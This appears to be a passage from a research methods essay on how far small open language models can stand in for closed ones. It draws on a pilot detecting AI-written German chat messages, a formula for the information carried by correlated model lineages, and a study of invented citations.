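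Laubrock's pilot with four closed models shows how a small stand-in model can lead researchers to the wrong problem. The closed models judged short German chat messages, some of which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Each of the four identified at most 16 percent of the AI-written messages, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely recognized their own. The binary answers alone suggest that all four had the same weakness.

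Their confidence ratings suggest otherwise. The table gives the range of AUC over five versions of the prompt.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.20–0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53–0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.63–0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69–0.90 |

GPT-5.4-mini ranked the messages the wrong way round, as the final Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models did. The larger models ranked them better than chance but tended not to answer "AI". Learning which training stage inverted the ranking in a small open model might help explain GPT-5.4-mini, but it would not explain Claude Opus 4.6, whose ranking was not inverted.

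### What agreement between lineages is worth

Agreement counts for less when lineages share data, teachers or developers. If the results of any two lineages have a correlation of ρ, then n lineages provide as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for these families. If it were 0.3, seven lineages would be worth 2.5 independent ones, and no number of further lineages with the same correlation could raise the total above 3.3.

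Testing Tülu 3 70B as well as Tülu 3 8B mainly shows whether size matters, since both use the same recipe. Agreement between OLMo 2 and Apertus is more informative, because separate institutions trained them from different base models, and Apertus's SFT set is about four times as large as OLMo 2's.

Adding a new model family can also overturn a result that looked general. In the first round of the citation study, asking for references made all three base models invent fewer of them. When the study added the base model of Qwen2.5 72B, asking for references raised its rate of invented ones from 47.8 to 71.7 percent, much as it did in post-trained models. Two of the original three base models were Llama 3.1 at different sizes, so their agreement was weaker evidence of a general pattern than agreement among three separate families would have been.

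InternLM2 is enough to refute the claim that SFT always makes cooperation more sensitive to a long history, whether or not it resembles any closed model. A positive claim about a closed product does depend on that resemblance. Outsiders can test part of it without checkpoints by varying the prompts and seeing whether the open and closed models respond alike, as the citation study did in its exploratory phase. A close match would make it more plausible that the models share a behavior, but either SFT or preference training could have produced that behavior.
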